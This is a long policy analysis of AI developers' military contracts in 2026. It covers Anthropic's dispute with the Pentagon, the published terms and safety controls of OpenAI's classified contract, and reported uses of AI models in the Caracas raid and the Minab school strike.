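Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that even a rule like "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the rule is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions. Voters can't remove Amodei for deciding badly, as they can a president. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and has reason to please it, but that doesn't weaken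 his point about interpretation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a narrower argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying something the military depends on while reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure what they have. Swingle told the appeals judges there was also a "very real prospect of new red lines" beyond the existing two.

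Her worry is plausible. Anthropic's judgment about what its models can safely do will change as the models change, and a responsible developer might well discover a third dangerous use. Anthropic could answer that it had been dropping limits, not adding them. But Luckey, Thayer and Swingle are right that a military can't plan around a tool if somebody else may change its permitted uses.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026). If that is true, the two limits would hardly have restricted the Pentagon in practice, and the dispute was about who sets such rules. Anthropic would also have lost its contracts to prevent things that weren't going to happen, at least under the Pentagon's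 current leadership.

### Wiblin's replies

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied to Anthropic's critics in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), published the day before Lin's first ruling. He concedes to Luckey that a supplier's scruples are inconvenient, and that this might justify ending the contract. But he denies that democracy requires anyone to supply their labour or products for every purpose the government chooses, under threat of destruction. He thinks a state that can demand this is closer to China or North Korea.

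He adds that a wise defence secretary might welcome limits because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as said the military should use them however it wants. He also says that Anthropic's contract would not have let it cut the military off suddenly, and that the Pentagon later accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

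Wiblin's main reply succeeds against the designation, but it doesn't answer part of Luckey's argument. Thayer, who defends the designation, also agrees that a company may decline to sell to the military. They disagree about whether a company may sell to the military and still keep limits. The poll doesn't settle that, because a majority that wants limits can ask Congress to pass them, and many respondents may have known little about the contracts.

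A better answer to Luckey is that the democratic objection is weak while suppliers are easy to replace and grows stronger as they become harder to replace. When eight companies can do the work, one company's limits don't stop an elected government from doing anything lawful, because it can buy from another, as the Pentagon did. If one company alone had AGI, its usage limits would work almost like laws that nobody had voted for.

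This creates a difficulty for developers that expect AGI soon. A limit does little good if the Pentagon can easily buy from another developer, but if it can't, the company is deciding how a democracy may defend itself. Anthropic could reasonably say that its limits should last only until Congress acts. That argument is stronger for surveillance, where Anthropic can name the gap in the law, than for an open-ended power to add limits later.

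Wiblin also answers Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says in comparing it to nuclear weapons, no government will let a private company control it. He concluded that Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that predicting such behaviour doesn't justify it. He also doubts that fear of private superweapons motivated the Pentagon, since a government with that fear would regulate the whole industry and wouldn't offer rival companies looser terms.

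The evidence in Lin's ruling supports Wiblin's view of the officials' motive. They complained about arrogance and the press far more than about a company growing too strong. Wiblin also expected Anthropic to win an injunction, which it did a day later. But he hoped the case would set a precedent that protected the whole industry, and the appeals court has since set one in the opposite direction. Thompson's forecast may still prove right when the models are more powerful, whatever motivated officials in 2026.

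The investor Marc Andreessen made the remaining charge, hypocrisy, when he wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answers that people can want safety rules for AI without wanting every use of state power over AI companies, just as they can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when he closes them to collect bribes. This reply seems sufficient, since Andreessen's charge would apply to someone who wanted the executive to control AI without legal limits, and few supporters of AI regulation have asked for that.

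### Should Anthropic have been there at all?

Critics of military AI can instead fault Anthropic for cooperating too much. By the time it refused, its models had been helping with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations for well over a year. It had allowed offensive hacking, agreed to drop most of its remaining limits, and kept two for which it couldn't check compliance. Anthropic said in its statement that it had never objected to a particular military operation. On this view, the company and the Pentagon agreed about nearly everything, and the company refused after it had already shown the Pentagon how useful frontier models are.

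Amodei's remarks support these critics. In June 2026 he was asked about an American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. He said Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it, but that such a use wouldn't have violated the company's limits. Anyone who thinks complicity depends on what one helps with, as Lepora and Goodin do, will find that troubling, because a terrible strike can fall outside the two dangerous kinds of use the limits name.

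Anthropic would answer that it wants democracies to have this technology because they are competing with autocracies, which is Amodei's argument. If that argument is right, supplying the Pentagon was the purpose and the limits were exceptions to it. The limits don't justify taking part if it is wrong.

Early participation did have one effect that a company that had never taken part couldn't have achieved. The Pentagon had to say in public what it wanted from AI suppliers, and Anthropic's lawsuit put its emails, memos and demands on the record. The opinion, on file at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that include retired military officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer wrote the one brief supporting the government. A company that had declined in 2024 would have attracted far less attention, as Rotblat did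 when he left Los Alamos. But Anthropic got this attention by refusing to give way, and it might have got some of it by refusing sooner.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline expired on 1 September 2026. By then, according to Michael, most of the classified work had moved. The department later announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including inside Maven, so the change took six to seven months. The eight companies with classified-network agreements gave it plenty of alternatives.

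The speed of the replacement therefore supports premise A2. In the replaceability formula, *p*, the chance of a substitute, was again 1. It is less clear whether the substitutes do the work as well, because the Pentagon has published no comparison and the officials who praise the new models also chose them.

Refusal didn't delay the work either, because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the handover, as it had offered to do before Trump and Hegseth ordered it to. The offer was responsible, since soldiers were relying on the system in a war, but it meant the military never had to manage without a frontier model.

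As far as anyone can measure, the limits themselves prevented little harm. While they were in force, the Pentagon said it didn't want the forbidden uses, and Anthropic couldn't verify this. Once the Pentagon objected to the limits, it replaced Anthropic. This suggests that *r*, the share of harm that a supplier's conditions prevent, is low, although a rule can restrain cautious officials without leaving any evidence.

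The government found it harder to do without Anthropic's newer models. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would share its new Mythos model with selected organisations to help them find and repair software flaws. Ten days later Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. A developer with a capability that nobody else offers evidently keeps some bargaining power, even with a government that has called it a threat.

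### What refusing cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are the company's own estimates, and it had an interest in making the damage look large. More than a hundred business customers asked about the measures in the first weeks. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The investment firm 1789 Capital, which has ties to Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

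The government answered that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since. Lin gave this little weight because the growth followed her order of 26 March, which had suspended the measures after four weeks. She was right that the growth doesn't disprove the forecast, but the forecast remains unconfirmed because nobody has seen what the full measures would do over a year. The appeals court's decision leaves Anthropic with a smaller loss, since it loses its defence business but can still sell to civilian agencies. After Lin's August ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

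Other developers now have to consider that they could be punished for refusing. Suppose a defence contract would bring a company $50 million in profit, and refusing it carries a 5% chance of a penalty that costs the company $3 billion. The expected penalty is $150 million, three times the profit. A company that would have refused on principle might sign because it fears the penalty. Lin thought this was the purpose, since officials announced the measures on social media before preparing any of the paperwork. She wrote that they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

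Before February 2026, a developer that accepted an any-lawful-use clause probably agreed with it or wanted the money. Since then, it may have signed because it feared being punished as Anthropic was, so the number of companies that have signed is weaker evidence of what the industry believes.

### Rivals' terms and Congress

Anthropic's refusal might have made it easier for competitors to ask for limits. OpenAI signed within hours of the ban and says its agreement includes similar limits, a claim the next section examines. Google signed two months later, on terms that outside lawyers consider weak. But OpenAI and Microsoft opposed using the designation to punish Anthropic, and Wiblin estimates that about 90% of the technology industry did too. Companies risked much less by opposing it in court than they would have by insisting on the same limits.

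The evidence on premise A4, that a refusal has little effect as an example, is mixed. Because of Anthropic, every later contract had to mention surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Google employees used Anthropic's stand in their own campaign. But no supplier is known to have won a limit as firm as the two that Anthropic lost its contracts over. The trade associations that wrote to Lin said their members feared similar treatment without warning.

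Congress could remove much of the disagreement by writing the limits into law. An any-lawful-use clause would then exclude the forbidden uses, because they would be illegal. Luckey and Hegseth would have little basis for calling the limits undemocratic, and no supplier would have to enforce the limits on its customer. The Pentagon also couldn't avoid them by switching to a less careful supplier, since they would apply to every company.

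The US House has already voted to close a large part of the surveillance gap Amodei described. In April 2024 it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records they otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

Congress is further from passing a law on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. A law could require a person to approve each attack, perhaps with exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming missiles, where there may be no time to get approval. It would need a way to check compliance on classified networks, which congressional committees and inspectors general can get access to but suppliers usually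 can't.

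## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to a classified contract

OpenAI went from banning military use of its models to putting them on the Pentagon's classified networks in just over two years. It says the public is safer when a careful developer works with the military and argues over the terms. This is close to the premise that a developer loses its influence if it leaves (A3). OpenAI's case is a good test of that premise because the company has published part of its contract, and a lawsuit has revealed more.

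### The end of the ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI then removed "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still mentioned weapons.

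An OpenAI spokesman said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. He wouldn't say whether the new rule against harming others excluded military use in general. That rule is hard to apply to an army, because armies often harm people lawfully. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could open up the lucrative defence market.

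TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that OpenAI employees have revealed that the Pentagon used the company's models while its ban on military use was in force. At the time, the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which held a licence to OpenAI's technology. A developer that wants to refuse military work therefore has to bind its licensees to the same restriction.

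By October 2024 OpenAI was pitching its products to the military while still promising to prohibit their use for weapons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). It also gave a political reason for working with the military, writing on the day the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security that AI could strengthen or undermine democratic values. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* describes the statement as a case for American leadership.

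### Drones, health care and "warfighting"

OpenAI's first big step into defence was a partnership with the weapons company Anduril, announced on 4 December 2024. The companies planned to start with anti-drone systems (Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024)), for which OpenAI would train its software on Anduril's data (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024)). This work is easy to justify, since shooting down an attacking drone saves soldiers and rarely kills anyone. But six months later, OpenAI's policy still barred using its services to "develop or use weapons" or "destroy property" (The American Bazaar's *DOD partners with OpenAI for a $200 million frontier AI pilot project* (2025)). Taken literally, that would forbid helping to shoot down a drone, so OpenAI was apparently making an exception for defence.

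In June 2025 OpenAI won its Pentagon contract, with $2 million of a possible $200 million paid up front, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). OpenAI said the work would improve service members' health care, how purchasing data is handled, and cyber defence, and that every use had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice also mentioned "warfighting", a word OpenAI's announcement did not use.

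The papers that The Intercept obtained with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology are closer to the Pentagon's version. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The prototypes were for combat, automated decisions, intelligence and logistics, and became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Later amendments added more products, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

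A supplier might influence its customer by advising it. The same papers provide for briefings and, in Google's case, seminars on "responsible AI". An engineer at such a meeting could warn that a model isn't reliable enough to rank targets, and an officer could drop a plan to use it for that. Outsiders don't know whether this has happened.

Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in these briefings. She told The Intercept that the companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and focus on dangers that they benefit from emphasizing, such as an arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Her criticism also applies to forecasts of AGI, because a developer that tells the Pentagon AGI is near, and that China may get it first, gives its customer a reason to buy.

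### "Minimal refusal rates"

Amendment P00003 to OpenAI's contract covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". It defines them as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An example of a refusal is the public version of ChatGPT declining to help decide which enemy fighters to hit first in a drone strike.

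Some refusals would be absurd in an army, such as declining to explain how a landmine works to the soldier clearing it. But the document doesn't list anything the model should still refuse. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards".

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to this wording. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI had accepted P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. He eventually said the released version wasn't final and promised to provide the correct one, but gave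 no date.

If OpenAI's account is true, it is the clearest public example of influence from inside, because the customer asked for a more obedient model and OpenAI successfully refused. But only the two parties vouch for the account. The 27 February version has the same heading on Mission Models, and the government redacted all the text under it.

### A deal made in a few days

As the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told his staff that he hoped to calm things down. He wanted a contract for classified work that covered "any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of uses to exclude. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February and announced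 it within hours of the designation against Anthropic. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Lawfare reports.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI. The company says it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards weren't ready. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

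That statement doesn't mention AGI, although AGI is the company's declared purpose. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter doesn't mention armed forces, but it commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it.

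A critic could say that licensing a model to an army for every lawful purpose breaks the promise about concentrated power. OpenAI responded in July 2026 in its principles for national security work, which begin with its AGI mission. The company accepts that governments could use increasingly capable, "eventually self-improving" AI to concentrate power, but argues that denying democracies such AI while authoritarian states obtain it would shift the balance of power against democracy. This is premise D2 again, and like Amodei's version, it supports supplying the Pentagon more strongly than it supports any particular contract terms.

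### The published terms

OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February and, after widespread criticism, additional language on surveillance on 2 March. Outsiders still don't have the full text, and Lawfare notes that OpenAI hasn't identified the type of contract. Altman wrote that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy", according to TechYes. Most of the original terms fit his description because they only require the Pentagon to follow rules that already bind it, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) also found.

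| Term | Stricter than existing rules? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes | No | Its own lawyers judge first what is lawful |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | No | No effect where no rule requires it |
| No taking over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval | No | Existing rules determine which decisions need it |
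| Autonomous systems must pass rigorous tests | No | The Pentagon runs the tests |
| Intelligence work must respect the Constitution and surveillance law | No | Agencies can lawfully buy personal data |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Hardly | A loose constraint may be enough |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | No | The exception is as wide as the law |
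| No intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data (March) | Yes | Doesn't clearly cover data gathered incidentally |
| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies (March) | Yes | A new agreement can lift it |

thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language. A supplier would normally negotiate what its licence covers, and Washington Technology describes such restrictions as basic procurement law. Under an any-lawful-use clause, by contrast, the supplier has to justify each exception.

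### Directive 3000.09 and the weapons clause

The weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy because there is no known American statute specifically on autonomous weapons, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force and realistic tests, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

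The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a certain valley for one hour, and an OpenAI model picks out each vehicle. If officials decide that the commander's order involved an appropriate level of human judgment, no rule requires further human control, so the clause doesn't apply. The contract then permits the attack, which Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would have forbidden.

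OpenAI's summary of the contract is much stricter than the clause. In it, OpenAI promises "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exception for cases where policy allows them. OpenAI relies on its technical controls to prevent uses that the clause permits but the summary rules out.

### What the March language added

The original surveillance terms did not rule out the purchase of Americans' data, which Amodei had complained about. The March language closes much of that gap. The Pentagon agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that this covers tracking people with commercially purchased data. Current law doesn't forbid such tracking, so OpenAI won a restriction that goes beyond the law.

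The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow some incidental tracking of Americans. If an analyst buys phone locations to follow foreign diplomats and the data includes thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was not deliberately tracking them. The term also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. That argument would be weak, because it would leave the reference to purchased data with almost no purpose, and courts usually avoid readings that make a term pointless.

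Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what OpenAI thinks "mass domestic surveillance" means. OpenAI says the Pentagon considers it illegal, yet the Pentagon would not let Anthropic forbid it. Both can be true if officials use the phrase only for surveillance that is already against the law. OpenAI sometimes seems to use it that way too. In a written reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance, along with war crimes and torture, as an example of illegal activity that its policies prohibit.

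The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) also depends on a definition. OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. When two agencies are this close, a limit on which agencies can use the model restricts less than a limit on what they can use it for.

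### If the rules change

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the contract's limits would stay the same if those rules were later loosened. The published text offers little support for this. It gives a date for only one policy, Directive 3000.09, in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The years attached to the surveillance laws are part of their names, and Congress has amended those laws many times.

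*All Lawful Use* calls OpenAI's argument dubious for similar reasons, and adds that contracts don't usually work this way. It also distinguishes statutes, which the Pentagon can't change, from the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. The weapons clause is therefore the least secure. A company that expects AGI within a few years has to allow for the possibility that the Pentagon will issue a new directive, written for much more capable weapons, while the contract is still in force.

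OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would then lose its influence, as if it had refused at the start, and it might face the kind of retaliation Anthropic faced. The threat to leave is more credible when a contract is about to expire. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a two-year term, so unless an amendment has extended it, the company will have a chance to renegotiate in 2027.

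### Controls that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It bases much of this claim on technical measures.

1. The models run only in the cloud, in data centres. OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone.
2. OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", the filters and training that make a model decline some requests. It includes classifiers, smaller programs that scan for forbidden uses, and OpenAI says it can update them and use them to check that the Pentagon respects the limits.
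3. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the users, and cleared safety researchers can follow what happens.

On paper this gives OpenAI the means of checking its customer that Anthropic lacked, and it would answer the main complaint of Google's protesters.

Keeping its models in the cloud is a weaker barrier to autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", which is true only if the whole system has to fit inside the weapon. Cloud-only deployment does rule out a drone that carries the model on board and keeps searching for targets after losing its radio link. But a model in a data centre could sort through drone video, choose targets and send coordinates to weapons that need only simple software to reach them.

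Classifiers handle context poorly. A request to find patterns in the movements of 10,000 phones looks much the same whether the phones belong to enemy soldiers or to protesters in Ohio. To distinguish them, a classifier would need information about where the data came from and what the analyst was authorised to do. A researcher with a security clearance might find this out, but the government grants clearances and can withdraw them. A researcher who saw something alarming also could not lawfully describe it to the public.

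It is also unclear whether OpenAI or the Pentagon has the final say if a filter blocks something lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but none of the contract language it has published gives it that right. The right may be in the redacted "System Oversight" section. If so, the Pentagon has given OpenAI a power to interrupt operations that it said it feared another supplier having, and perhaps it trusts OpenAI more. Without that right, OpenAI can keep its filters in place only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

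Khlaaf objects to corporate safeguards for a different reason. She worries that private companies are making decisions about warfare that are a state's obligation, including which guardrails limit its use of force. Her objection is close to Luckey's complaint about Anthropic, and better classifiers wouldn't satisfy either of them. She would presumably want public rules in place of the companies' rules, while he would leave more to the commander.

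### Looser limits in July

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which accompanied the July principles, repeats the company's three limits from February and calls them consistent with the principles. The principles are looser on weapons. OpenAI now opposes the use of force "without appropriate human judgment", which it says doesn't require a human decision on every action but does require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. The drones in the valley could meet this standard, since their commander set all three.

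The principles also allow offensive military operations, and targeting under "heightened scrutiny". The contract already permitted most of this, so OpenAI is being more candid here than it was in February. The principles are stricter on surveillance in some ways. They protect everyone within a country, not only citizens, and they rule out using AI to infer sensitive traits about people and then disadvantage them.

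OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into something like case law. It hired David Kris, a national security expert, to help with the process and give independent judgment. But it has promised to share the resulting precedents only with its own staff, and only where secrecy allows, so outsiders won't be able to check whether it has ever turned down a project on principle.

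### Who influenced whom?

Showing that a developer did good by working with the Pentagon would require evidence that the Pentagon wanted something harmful, that the developer objected, and that the Pentagon changed its plans because of the objection. That evidence could come from earlier and later versions of a contract, a count of blocked requests, or a report by an inspector general.

The March language on purchased data comes closest. The text is public and stricter than the law. But OpenAI asked for it only after a public outcry, largely from people who had no contract to lose, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agreement seemed in danger if nobody addressed the surveillance problem. OpenAI was useful because it could turn public pressure into contract language, which an outsider couldn't have done.

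OpenAI's other requests have had less visible success. It asked the Pentagon to settle with Anthropic, which remains excluded. It asked that every developer get the same terms, but Google's reported terms are weaker on surveillance. In a July statement, OpenAI also said it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but it did not name a particular bill.

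Meanwhile, OpenAI's rules have moved closer to what the Pentagon wants. The company dropped its ban on military use in 2024, accepted an any-lawful-use clause in February 2026, and in July declined to rule out targeting. It has also hired former Pentagon officials. Caroline Zier, who leads its national security initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to a defence secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, became its adviser on national security modernisation, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. Such people know how to get a warning heard in the Pentagon, but they may also make the Pentagon's requests sound more reasonable inside OpenAI.

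The company's plans for oversight will produce little public evidence. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offers $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that supervise government. It says it does not oversee the government and shouldn't. Only authorised officials will see what those bodies find with its tools. That may be the right division of labour, but it leaves voters unable to judge whether OpenAI's presence has prevented anything. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes minimal transparency in the Pentagon's use of AI generally.

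OpenAI's statements from February, July and August give no example of a military request that its controls blocked. Secrecy could explain this, so the silence is only weak evidence that the controls have done nothing. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that the controls had stopped a serious misuse, and that the public would have had a 20% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing should lower that person's estimate only to about 44%. OpenAI could supply better evidence without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many requests its classifiers block each year and how often the Pentagon asks it to relax them. The government could also release the signed version of P00003 and the draft that OpenAI says it rejected.

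## AI models in military operations and war games

The US military used AI models in the war with Iran in 2026, and reportedly in a raid on Venezuela. These operations help test two premises of the case for refusal: that nobody can yet make the models reliable enough for military work (R2), and that a developer can't see or stop misuse on a classified network (R3). Researchers have also tested R2 by having models play out simulated nuclear crises. So far the evidence for R3 is much stronger than for R2.

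### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that To Vima (2026) republished, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, Anthropic would not say whether it was true, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

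Nobody has publicly explained what Claude did in the raid. It may have helped to plan it or only summarised documents. Venezuela's defence ministry said that 83 people died, according to a Guardian article posted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, but no published account connects any of those deaths with Claude. Reporters pointed out that Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude for violence, but the company's government customers had looser rules, which the raid may not have broken.

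*The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Axios reporting that Anthropic then contacted Palantir to raise concerns about how the military had used the model. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask, but a senior administration official told Axios that the inquiry had alarmed the Pentagon because it suggested that Anthropic might not approve of the raid.

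### From sensor data to a proposed target

The evidence about Iran is firmer. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Pentagon later removed Claude from Maven, which confirms that Claude had been part of it. In late March the military was still using Claude to support the bombing, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. No official has said which strikes, if any, depended on Claude's output.

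Press accounts of Maven describe roughly these steps:

1. Maven brings together more than 150 streams of data, and the military's main intelligence database also feeds into targeting.
2. Claude and other AI tools go through this material and pick out "points of interest" for intelligence officers.
3. The system ranks possible targets by strategic importance and helps match each one with a weapon.
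4. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the target, and a crew launches the weapon.

In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

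A language model could introduce an error at the second step, for example by shortening "former barracks" to "barracks" in a summary. But the target could also be wrong because the database was out of date, even if every model in the system worked as designed.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said 168 to 180 people died. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes a journalist who said nobody had independently confirmed those figures. Bloomberg later counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission also put the toll at more than 150. As of late September, the US government had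 not publicly accepted responsibility.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the military fed it into Maven, which then recommended the site as a target for the first day.

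Officials have given different accounts of AI's role. Futurism reports that in March some told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, had relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

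The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools.

These accounts can all be true. People left a wrong entry in a database, software quickly added it to a target list, and some of the people who should have caught the mistake assumed the software would. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and they may prefer to blame a machine or a budget cut rather than a colleague. The full investigation could settle much of this, but in October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

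The investigators also pointed to staff cuts. Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a careful review takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working 12 hours a day could finish in a little over four days, but one person would need about six weeks. Careful review of a long target list is therefore possible, but only with enough reviewers.

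If R2 is a claim about models, Minab is weak evidence for it, since nobody has shown that a model made a mistake. Minab is better evidence that the military can't yet be trusted to use such tools carefully when it is in a hurry. A developer deciding whether to sign a contract has to consider both the model's reliability and the military's care in using it, because the model will work inside whatever system the customer builds.

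### "A human makes the final decision"

Amodei said in June 2026 that he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision, so the strike had not crossed Anthropic's limits. He also said he didn't know what role Claude had played, according to Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*.

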